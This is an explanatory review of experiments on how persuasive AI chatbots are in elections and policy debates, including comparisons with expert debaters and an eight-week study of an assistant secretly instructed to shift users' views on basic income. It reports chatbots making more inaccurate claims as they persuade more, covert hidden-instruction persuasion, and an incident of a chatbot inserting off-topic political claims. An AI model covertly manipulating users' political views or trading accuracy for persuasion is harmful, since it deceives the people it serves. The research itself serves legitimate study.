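The researchers repeated the experiment before Canada's federal election in April 2025 and Poland's presidential election in May and June. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or Karol Nawrocki, whom the right-wing Law and Justice party backed. Everyone discussed policy, and the chatbots no longer tried to discourage opponents from voting. The researchers also randomly varied the model, using GPT and DeepSeek in both countries and also Llama in Canada, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were.

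The effects were more than three times as large as in the United States. In both countries, each chatbot moved people about 5 points on the preference scale, so the groups with opposing chatbots ended up about 10 points apart. People who had favoured the other candidate moved further. In its published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports a change in stated votes of roughly 10 percentage points among people who had planned to vote for the other side.

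Polish participants also said how they would vote in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. Support for each candidate was higher among people who had talked with his chatbot than among those who had talked with his opponent's, by 11 points for Trzaskowski and 13 for Nawrocki. Both gaps were larger than in the crowded first round, and Nawrocki's was about double its first-round size. Presumably some people who wouldn't abandon a minor candidate in the first round could be persuaded about the final two.

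Nawrocki won the real runoff by 1.8 points. In the Polish experiment, one chatbot moved the margin by about 12 points among the people it talked to. If a third of that effect lasted, Trzaskowski's campaign would have needed the chatbot to talk to more than 40% of all voters to close the gap. The one-third figure comes from the American experiment, the only one with a follow-up survey.

Lin and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the smaller American effect. Voters already knew a great deal about Trump and somewhat less about Harris. The United States has two main parties, while Canada and Poland have several. The American chatbot also gave mixed messages when it argued for a candidate but told the same person not to vote. The experiments don't separate these explanations. The first fits evidence from ordinary campaigning, where messages have the least effect in presidential races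 between familiar candidates.

### A ballot measure in Massachusetts

The largest effects were on the least familiar subject, Question 4, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people discussed it. This was the only experiment with a control group, whose members talked with a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Comparing the groups removes any change in people's answers that comes simply from chatting with a machine or answering the same question twice.

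Participants who were strongly against the measure got either a chatbot urging a yes vote or the one about cats. Those who got the political chatbot ended up 15 points more favourable on a 100-point scale than those who got the cat chatbot. Strong supporters who got a chatbot urging a no vote ended up about 6 points less favourable than their control group. The 193 people in between had no control group. Half got the yes chatbot and half the no chatbot, and the two halves finished 23 points apart. The groups were small, and the 15-point figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. But even the low end of the range for people in the middle, 17 points, is well above any effect in the presidential experiments.

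| Vote | People compared | Gap on the 100-point scale between groups with opposing chatbots | Gap in stated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 points for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 523 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |
| Massachusetts Question 4, undecided and moderate voters | 193 | 22.7 | not measured |

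The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people whose chatbot had the full set of instructions. The other participants talked with versions that the researchers had restricted in some way.

### The comparison with video advertisements

The most repeated claim about the American experiment is that a chatbot is about four times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement. That figure is based on the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters, whereas the advertising estimates of Coppock, Hill and Vavreck average over everyone who watched. They found that an advertisement changed a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.25 points on a 100-point scale. Averaged over everyone, each chatbot moved people by about 1.4 points. The measures also differ, because Coppock and colleagues asked about one candidate at a time and Lin and colleagues asked people to choose between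 two.

Stated votes are easier to compare. An advertisement moved them by about 0.7 points and the chatbots by 2.1 and 1.4, so the chatbots were two to three times as effective. But the chatbots held people's attention for about eight minutes, while a typical television spot lasts 30 seconds. The advertisements and chatbots were also tested in separate experiments, on different people in different years. In reply to a reviewer, the researchers described the chatbot effects as "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US race. The effects in Canada and Poland are clearly larger, though nobody has run matching advertising experiments there.

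### When the chatbot could not use facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence, and these chatbots used metaphors instead. One described Carney as a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters and then as a skilled gardener.

They were much less persuasive. In Canada the gap between opposing chatbots fell from about 10 points to 4, and in Poland from about 10 to 2. The Polish chatbot for Nawrocki had no detectable effect on participants overall, and it moved his own supporters about 3 points toward Trzaskowski. Two other Polish versions left out either the tailoring to each person or the detailed advice on how to persuade, and neither change made a significant difference. The next section covers a much larger British study that examines why.

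Lin and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence are central to how the chatbots persuade, and that this counts against theories that partisans ignore evidence they dislike. One reviewer objected that the no-facts instructions were confusing and "extremely lobotomizing", since they also banned critical thinking and rational argument. Lin and colleagues responded by publishing sample messages, which are coherent, and by showing that chatbots given these instructions hardly used facts. But those chatbots also made fewer attempts to answer objections in advance or to get people to think a question through. The experiment therefore shows that reasoned argument as a whole matters, but not how much of the loss in persuasion came from removing facts alone.

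### Why the chatbots for right-wing candidates were less accurate

The researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' statements were accurate. A separate AI model from the company Perplexity searched the web and scored each statement's accuracy from 0 to 100. In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The gap was smaller in Canada (about 2 points) and Poland (about 6) for chatbots with the full instructions, but the right-wing candidate's chatbot again scored lower in both countries.

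Because an AI fact-checker might itself be biased, the researchers tested theirs. On 207 news articles, its ratings matched the average of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the professionals matched one another. The researchers also showed 80 of its verdicts to a balanced group of about 800 Democrats and Republicans, and on average the group agreed with every one. However, the scores seem to reflect slant as well as falsehood. The model gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mainly because it was subjective and one-sided. The exact size of the gap is therefore doubtful, though this problem affected the praise for both candidates.

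The gap also appeared when the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the participants. The pro-Trump replies scored lower for all 12. Vargiu and Nai (2025), two political communication researchers who had reviewed the paper, suggest in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the cause is an imbalance in what the models "know". A model that has learned more accurate material in favour of one candidate would have fewer accurate claims to use when arguing for the other. The models may also be repeating false claims that are common in the human writing they learned from. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't test either explanation.

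There is little sign that the inaccuracy made the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about character. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author, told Science News. But the researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, so a chatbot built to lie might do better or worse.

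### Whether the effects would carry over to a campaign

Rand told Scientific American that the findings are evidence against the view that it is extremely hard to change people's minds about politics. They show that people can change their minds in a conversation they have agreed to have. They are also compatible with Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero, since people in field experiments don't give most of the contact they receive eight minutes of attention.

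A reviewer pointed out that people who join paid panels and talk with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than other voters. The researchers agreed, and added to the paper that getting voters to engage, especially opponents, would be a major challenge and that the effects might be smaller among people who don't volunteer. Their analysis is consistent with this, since participants who trusted AI more tended to move further and those more involved in politics moved less. A campaign's chatbot would probably attract people who are comfortable with AI, but many of them would be engaged supporters whose votes the campaign already had. An eight-week field experiment, described later, tests a chatbot in conditions closer to ordinary use.

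Participants also heard only one side. Vargiu and Nai note that in a real campaign, contrasting messages compete for attention and people can ignore any source they like. When a reviewer raised the problem of competing messages, the experimenters pointed to the large effects in Canada and Poland, where the campaigns were under way. This is only a partial answer, because no participant there talked to both chatbots or returned weeks later. The experiments would be more informative if some people had talked to a chatbot for each candidate, as would happen if both campaigns had one.

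Accounts of the study differ on whether participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they did. According to the paper's supplement, however, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real instructions only in the debriefing. Voters may be less wary of a chatbot they think is neutral, so a campaign that labelled its chatbot honestly might get a smaller effect than the experiment did. A covert operation would not have that disadvantage.

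Nobody checked whether participants voted as they said they would. The researchers replied that they had debriefed people before the election to avoid influencing real votes. That is a good ethical reason, but it means every result depends on what participants said. The data are public, so outsiders can rerun the statistics, but the researchers release the conversation transcripts and the chatbot's code only on request, because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

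## Why chatbots out-argue people, and what tailoring adds

The experiments with candidates suggested that chatbots lose much of their persuasive power when they can't use facts. Larger experiments on policy issues help explain this, and some compare chatbots with skilled human persuaders. Most of these larger experiments measure agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100, so their results are in points on that scale, not shares of voters.

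### Static messages written by AI

Early research tested text that people simply read. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), using six articles that investigators had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence or two from each article, plus unrelated articles as examples of style, and had it write its own versions. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4% among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions.

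With better-written instructions, and counting only the best of three outputs on each topic, GPT-3 reached 52.7%. That figure overstates the model's persuasiveness, because the researchers used the survey results themselves to pick the best outputs. People also answered straight after reading, and the topics were obscure. Few respondents can have had firm opinions on who was paying for the wall, for example.

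AI may help propagandists more by increasing their output than by improving their wording. *Generative propaganda*, a 2025 paper, examined DC Weekly, a state-backed website that started using AI tools partway through its operation, and found that the tools helped it publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, by Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, showed in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written messages can also shift opinion on issues that divide the parties, such as an assault weapons ban.

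If larger models wrote much more persuasive messages, the danger would grow with each generation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in spring 2024 with 25,982 American adults, 24 models and ten policy issues. A message from a model of average size moved readers about 5.8 points. No model did significantly better than messages written by the researchers. A model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) did about as well as the leading commercial models of the time, which were probably dozens of times larger.

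The smallest models were unpersuasive largely because they wrote incoherently or drifted off topic. Once a model reliably avoids those faults, extra size adds little. The researchers' best-fitting curve predicts that a model ten times larger than the largest they assumed would gain less than one point in persuasiveness. That estimate covers only the effect of size, and only for single messages of 150 to 250 words, which leave a more capable model little room to use its knowledge.

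### What makes a conversation persuasive

The largest study of persuasive chatbots is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers analysed more than 91,000 conversations. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

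Conversations persuaded people more than static text did. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than that. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its experiments were much smaller. In the British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

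Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could add more. The later of two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the 3.2-point gain the researchers' curve predicts from a hundred times more computing power.

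The researchers also tried to train models specifically for persuasion. Fine-tuning models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no clear effect. They had more success with a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6. With the reward model, a downloadable model of eight billion parameters was at least as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, and a model of that size is small enough for a covert operation to run on its own computers.

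The instructions also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. Researchers told each chatbot either to use one of eight strategies or simply to be as persuasive as it could. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the simple instruction. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Human campaigners favour both techniques, which may still work well when people use them, since the experiment tested only a chatbot's version.

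Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of these gains to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use information, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models. The correlation is strong, but the researchers randomly assigned models and instructions, not the number of claims, so something else that changes with the instructions could explain part of it.

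Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. For the later version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model producing 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. Smithsonian magazine reported that Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, called for urgent attention to misinformation spread by AI.

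A chatbot that combined the best model, instructions, training and personal data would move people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those initially opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

### Chatbots against skilled people

While those experiments compared chatbots with each other, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people who had strong reasons to win, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions by typing messages to a stranger, who wasn't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

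The researchers sought out good human persuaders. They started with 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel, then held a four-round tournament for 1,154 others and invited about the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

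| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

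The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead before coaching, measured within the same experiments, had been 6.0 points.

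Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the same speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The number of exchanges per conversation stayed the same, so the AI's earlier lead hadn't come from keeping people talking longer.

So the AI won because it could say far more in the time, not because it argued better, word for word, than a well-prepared champion. The researchers think the extra facts mattered most, since the handicap cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of how well they felt understood. But the handicap changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered more. The claim counts also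 don't fully fit the researchers' explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which puts them at between four and five. They did as well as the slowed AI did with 12, so a good debater seems to get more out of each claim.

The advantage may be specific to typed conversation. The platform blocked copying and pasting, but a volunteer who texts voters can paste in prepared replies. A canvasser talks much faster than anyone types, and an AI speaking aloud can't deliver 300 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken conversation to future research.

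Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones in these experiments, and people were very bad at telling when their partner had made things up. A campaign that cared only about votes would therefore gain little from checking its chatbot's facts, unless journalists or opponents caught the errors.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers got new answers from 2,782 participants. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. Only 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with roughly 40% after one month in the earlier study, which suggests that a single conversation in January would do little for a candidate in November. Repeating the conversation might help, but these experiments didn't test that.

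As in the candidate experiments, participants were paid for their attention. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI's lead over professionals probably does not yet hold outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues add that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

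### Which models persuade most, and a challenge to the facts explanation

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. The paper measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, so its results are in percentage points and can't be compared directly with the scale points above.

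In the second experiment, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 points on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error are wide, but the order was the same on both issues. In the first experiment, three months earlier, a Claude model also came first, and Grok came last on most measures. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

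The first experiment also included a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued for the lower college fees. The video raised support by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. In the minimum wage experiment, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study instead, and the chatbots again had the larger effect. As in the candidate experiments, the chatbots held people's attention for much longer than the videos.

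The 13.5-point effect of a short video is a good reason not to read any of these figures as changes in votes. The presidential campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved the intended vote by about 0.7 of a point. The effects differ because people change their answers more readily about college fees than about a presidential candidate, not because videos have become more persuasive since 2016. The same readiness raised the chatbots' figures.

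Chen and colleagues tested the British study's fact-based instructions and, unlike that study, found no overall gain over simply telling the chatbot to persuade. The results differed sharply by model. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people with the plain instructions and only 11.0% with the fact-based ones, which seemed to work slightly better for Claude and Grok. The researchers also had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Conversations with more cited sources and numbers were no more persuasive, and those in which the chatbot rebutted the participant's position were less persuasive.

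The technique most closely linked to persuasion was urging people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a representative. GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain instructions. But the persuasion may have come first, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing something to a person who already seems won over.

Both sets of findings are compatible with the idea that a model persuades well because it has plenty of relevant things to say. Chen and colleagues cast doubt on the narrower idea that telling any model to pile up facts will make it more persuasive. An experiment that varied only the number of claims would do more to settle the question than another comparison of instructions.

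People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Everyone talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was hard-coded, so they saw no point in trying to change it. This can't easily explain chatbots' lead over debaters, because those participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. But it suggests that labelling a campaign chatbot as AI wouldn't necessarily make it less persuasive.

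Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, told Science News that in her research, people who knew more about how AI models work were less susceptible to them.

### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion affects an election only if the person acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. The main test was whether participants signed a real petition, which required them to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

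After chatting for about seven minutes, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation about 5% more of a small bonus payment.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Fact-based instructions were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A version that could combine all the strategies reached 23.7. The comparison covers only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. Still, opinions moved mainly among people who didn't support the cause at the start, while signatures came mainly from those who did.

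The canvassers in the comparison with experts were also less effective than the AI at getting people to act. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children over seven years, so the researchers used that charity for the final experiment. After a conversation with an AI or a canvasser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on donations.

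None of these experiments measured voting. The closest evidence is still what people told Lin and colleagues about how they would vote and how likely they were to turn out. Signing a petition is more like turning out than switching candidates, because people mostly sign petitions they already agree with. The petition results are therefore more worrying for mobilisation than the candidate experiments were. But participants could sign within minutes, with the page open, while most voters would have to remember to vote days later and perhaps queue.

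### What tailoring adds

Clogger, the machine that Fung and Lessig imagined, writes a separate message for each voter. AI makes that cheap, but experiments suggest that microtargeting makes messages only slightly more persuasive.

Some of the evidence for tailoring comes from advertisements made by people. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested video advertisements about immigration reform and a universal basic income on more than 23,000 Americans to work out which advertisement suited which kind of person. They then tested the matches on 5,000 others. MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that choosing the advertisement by one trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using more traits added nothing, and the benefit varied a lot between the two policies.

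In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues, tailored using up to nine facts about the reader, such as age, education and politics. The tailored messages moved people 4.8 points and an untailored message moved them 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong traits moved people 3.1 points. Each additional fact about the reader made no detectable difference.

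Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons why they found no benefit from tailoring. The best argument for a policy may be the best argument for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have a poor idea of what particular groups believe, or may reduce them to a stereotype that puts real members off. Other researchers objected that a null result doesn't prove tailoring useless. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they expected future experiments to find some benefit.

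Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, did find a benefit from tailoring. They matched advertisements to readers' openness to new experiences, a standard personality trait, and had ChatGPT write versions for people high and low in it. People rated the matched advertisements as slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that, for a typical mismatch, better matching would persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000, and note that election margins are often smaller. But "persuaded" here means rating the advertisement above the midpoint of a five-point scale. The researchers didn't measure whether readers' own opinions or votes changed, so the estimate can't be used to forecast an election.

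In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched advertisements. The warnings didn't remove the advertisements' persuasive advantage.

In the much larger British study of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, from including a person's stated views in the chatbot's instructions to training models on personal data. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, an improvement of about 5%, and no method added more than one point. This fits the Polish candidate experiment, where removing tailoring made no significant difference.

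The studies disagree mostly because they compare different things. Simchon and colleagues compared well-matched messages with badly matched ones, while Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored messages with a strong general message, which is the alternative a campaign has. Tappin and colleagues knew from testing which advertisement worked on whom, while GPT-4 had to guess from a list of traits. Conversation makes the comparison harder, because even a chatbot that starts with no personal data responds to what the person says. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews the field and cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but sets this against large studies that found little benefit from tailoring.

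A campaign could in principle get Tappin's kind of knowledge by testing constantly, which is how Clogger would learn. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling goods online can see who bought them, while reliable data on voters' attitudes and decisions are much harder to get. Ballots are secret, so a system like Clogger would have to learn from surveys, clicks and replies instead of votes.

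A 5% improvement from tailoring would add few votes. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to a million people and is as effective as the pro-Harris chatbot in the 2024 experiment, which raised her share by 2.1 points. That would be 21,000 votes on the day of the conversation. Tailoring would add about 1,000, and about 350 of those would remain if a third of the effect lasted. The campaign would gain about twice as many votes by getting another 100,000 people to talk to an untailored chatbot.

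These experiments tested what to say to voters, not which voters to approach. In Kalla and Broockman's research, Working America gained its extra votes by finding persuadable people, and AI may prove more useful for that than for choosing what to say. The experiments also used little personal data, only a few survey answers collected minutes before a single message or conversation. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most studies of AI persuasion use such one-off encounters. Tailoring a message to a list of nine traits is a weak test of Harari's forecast, which was about software that had spent months learning a person's moods.

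## An eight-week test of a persuasive chatbot in daily use

The assistant a person already uses for work and errands is the software best placed to learn their moods over months, and the company that runs it can change its behaviour for every user at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that seriously wanted to change its users' politics would be subtler. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant and had it covertly try to change its users' political views. Kalla also co-wrote the research on campaign contact that found an average effect of zero.

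### A purpose-built assistant

In summer 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. Although they paid participants, only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, file uploads and spoken conversation, and people could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5.

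For four weeks participants got used to it by doing paid tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims. On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- The 1,106 people in the control group kept the ordinary assistant.
- The 1,422 people in the covert group got an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, with no conditions attached.
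- The other 632 people kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey they then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of basic income.

The assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It was then to explain the policy and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it was not to bring up the policy. For participants who had no view either way, the side was chosen at random.

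The researchers picked basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, it fits into talk about work and money, and AI companies have a plausible motive to promote it. For each of the eight weeks, the researchers paid $4 to participants who had at least ten conversations with the chatbot, on any subject.

### What eight weeks changed

Before and after the conversation in the final survey, participants answered three questions about guaranteed incomes on five-point scales. For a yes-or-no measure, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and any other answer as a no.

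| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change on the yes-or-no item, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. The open conversation's effect is large throughout its range. The range for the covert arguments starts at zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about twice the estimate. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered in advance a test for movement in the intended direction only, which is easier to pass than a test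 for movement in either direction.

On the yes-or-no item, the range for the covert effect runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. The top of that range exceeds the 2.1 points by which the pro-Harris chatbot raised her share of stated votes in 2024. The experiment therefore rules out a large covert effect on this issue, but not one that could matter in a close contest.

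The effect also did not build up over time. Participants answered one of the basic income questions in each of seven weekly surveys, and the gap between the covert group and the others stayed within about 0.02 standard deviations of zero throughout.

The true gap between the two methods is probably somewhat smaller than tenfold. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. In the British experiments on policy issues, about 40% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, still four times the covert figure. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure the fading directly with another survey four weeks later, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

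### Why the covert arguments achieved so little

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 each. The researchers later classified about 18 of each person's conversations as giving the assistant an opening to raise the issue, and it used roughly one opening in nine. That came to about two mentions per person in eight weeks, or 3.4% of all conversations. A more heated issue would have offered fewer openings. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems and 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

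The mentions had also reached only a third of the group after five weeks. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and added suggested topics about the economy to the home page. That raised the share to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

When the assistant did bring up basic income, the sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. When arguing against the policy, the assistant often acknowledged the benefits before raising doubts, and it sometimes mentioned the policy without taking its assigned side.

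To separate low reach from weak arguments, the researchers estimated the effect on the people the assistant reached. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed nobody else's views, those 51% account for the whole average effect, and the effect on them is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.068 standard deviations (range zero to 0.136). This estimate may be too high, because some of the people counted as unreached did see a mention that took no clear side.

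Even so, 0.068 is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and the other factor of five comes from what happened once the subject came up. Part of that may be because the effect fades with time. Among people whose chats offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average effect was 0.099, about three times the figure for the whole group. But these people used the assistant differently from the rest, so the comparison isn't randomised.

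More exposure to persuasion didn't change participants' views more. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Because this compares about two short arguments with about one, it provides little evidence about the effect of fifty.

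Hidden instructions can still shift views when users set out to discuss the subject. Earlier in the summer, before the basic income test, the researchers gave a random half of the participants an assistant with a hidden instruction to defend social media's effects on mental health, and gave the other half one that presented both sides. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with their assigned assistant. Views in the first group shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. By nine weeks the difference was too small to detect.

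### What users noticed

The researchers designed the covert arguments to avoid suspicion, but some users sensed them anyway. People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was a little over 0.1 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for bias and persuasive intent were more than one standard deviation higher for the chatbot that argued openly than for a chatbot that discussed autumn.

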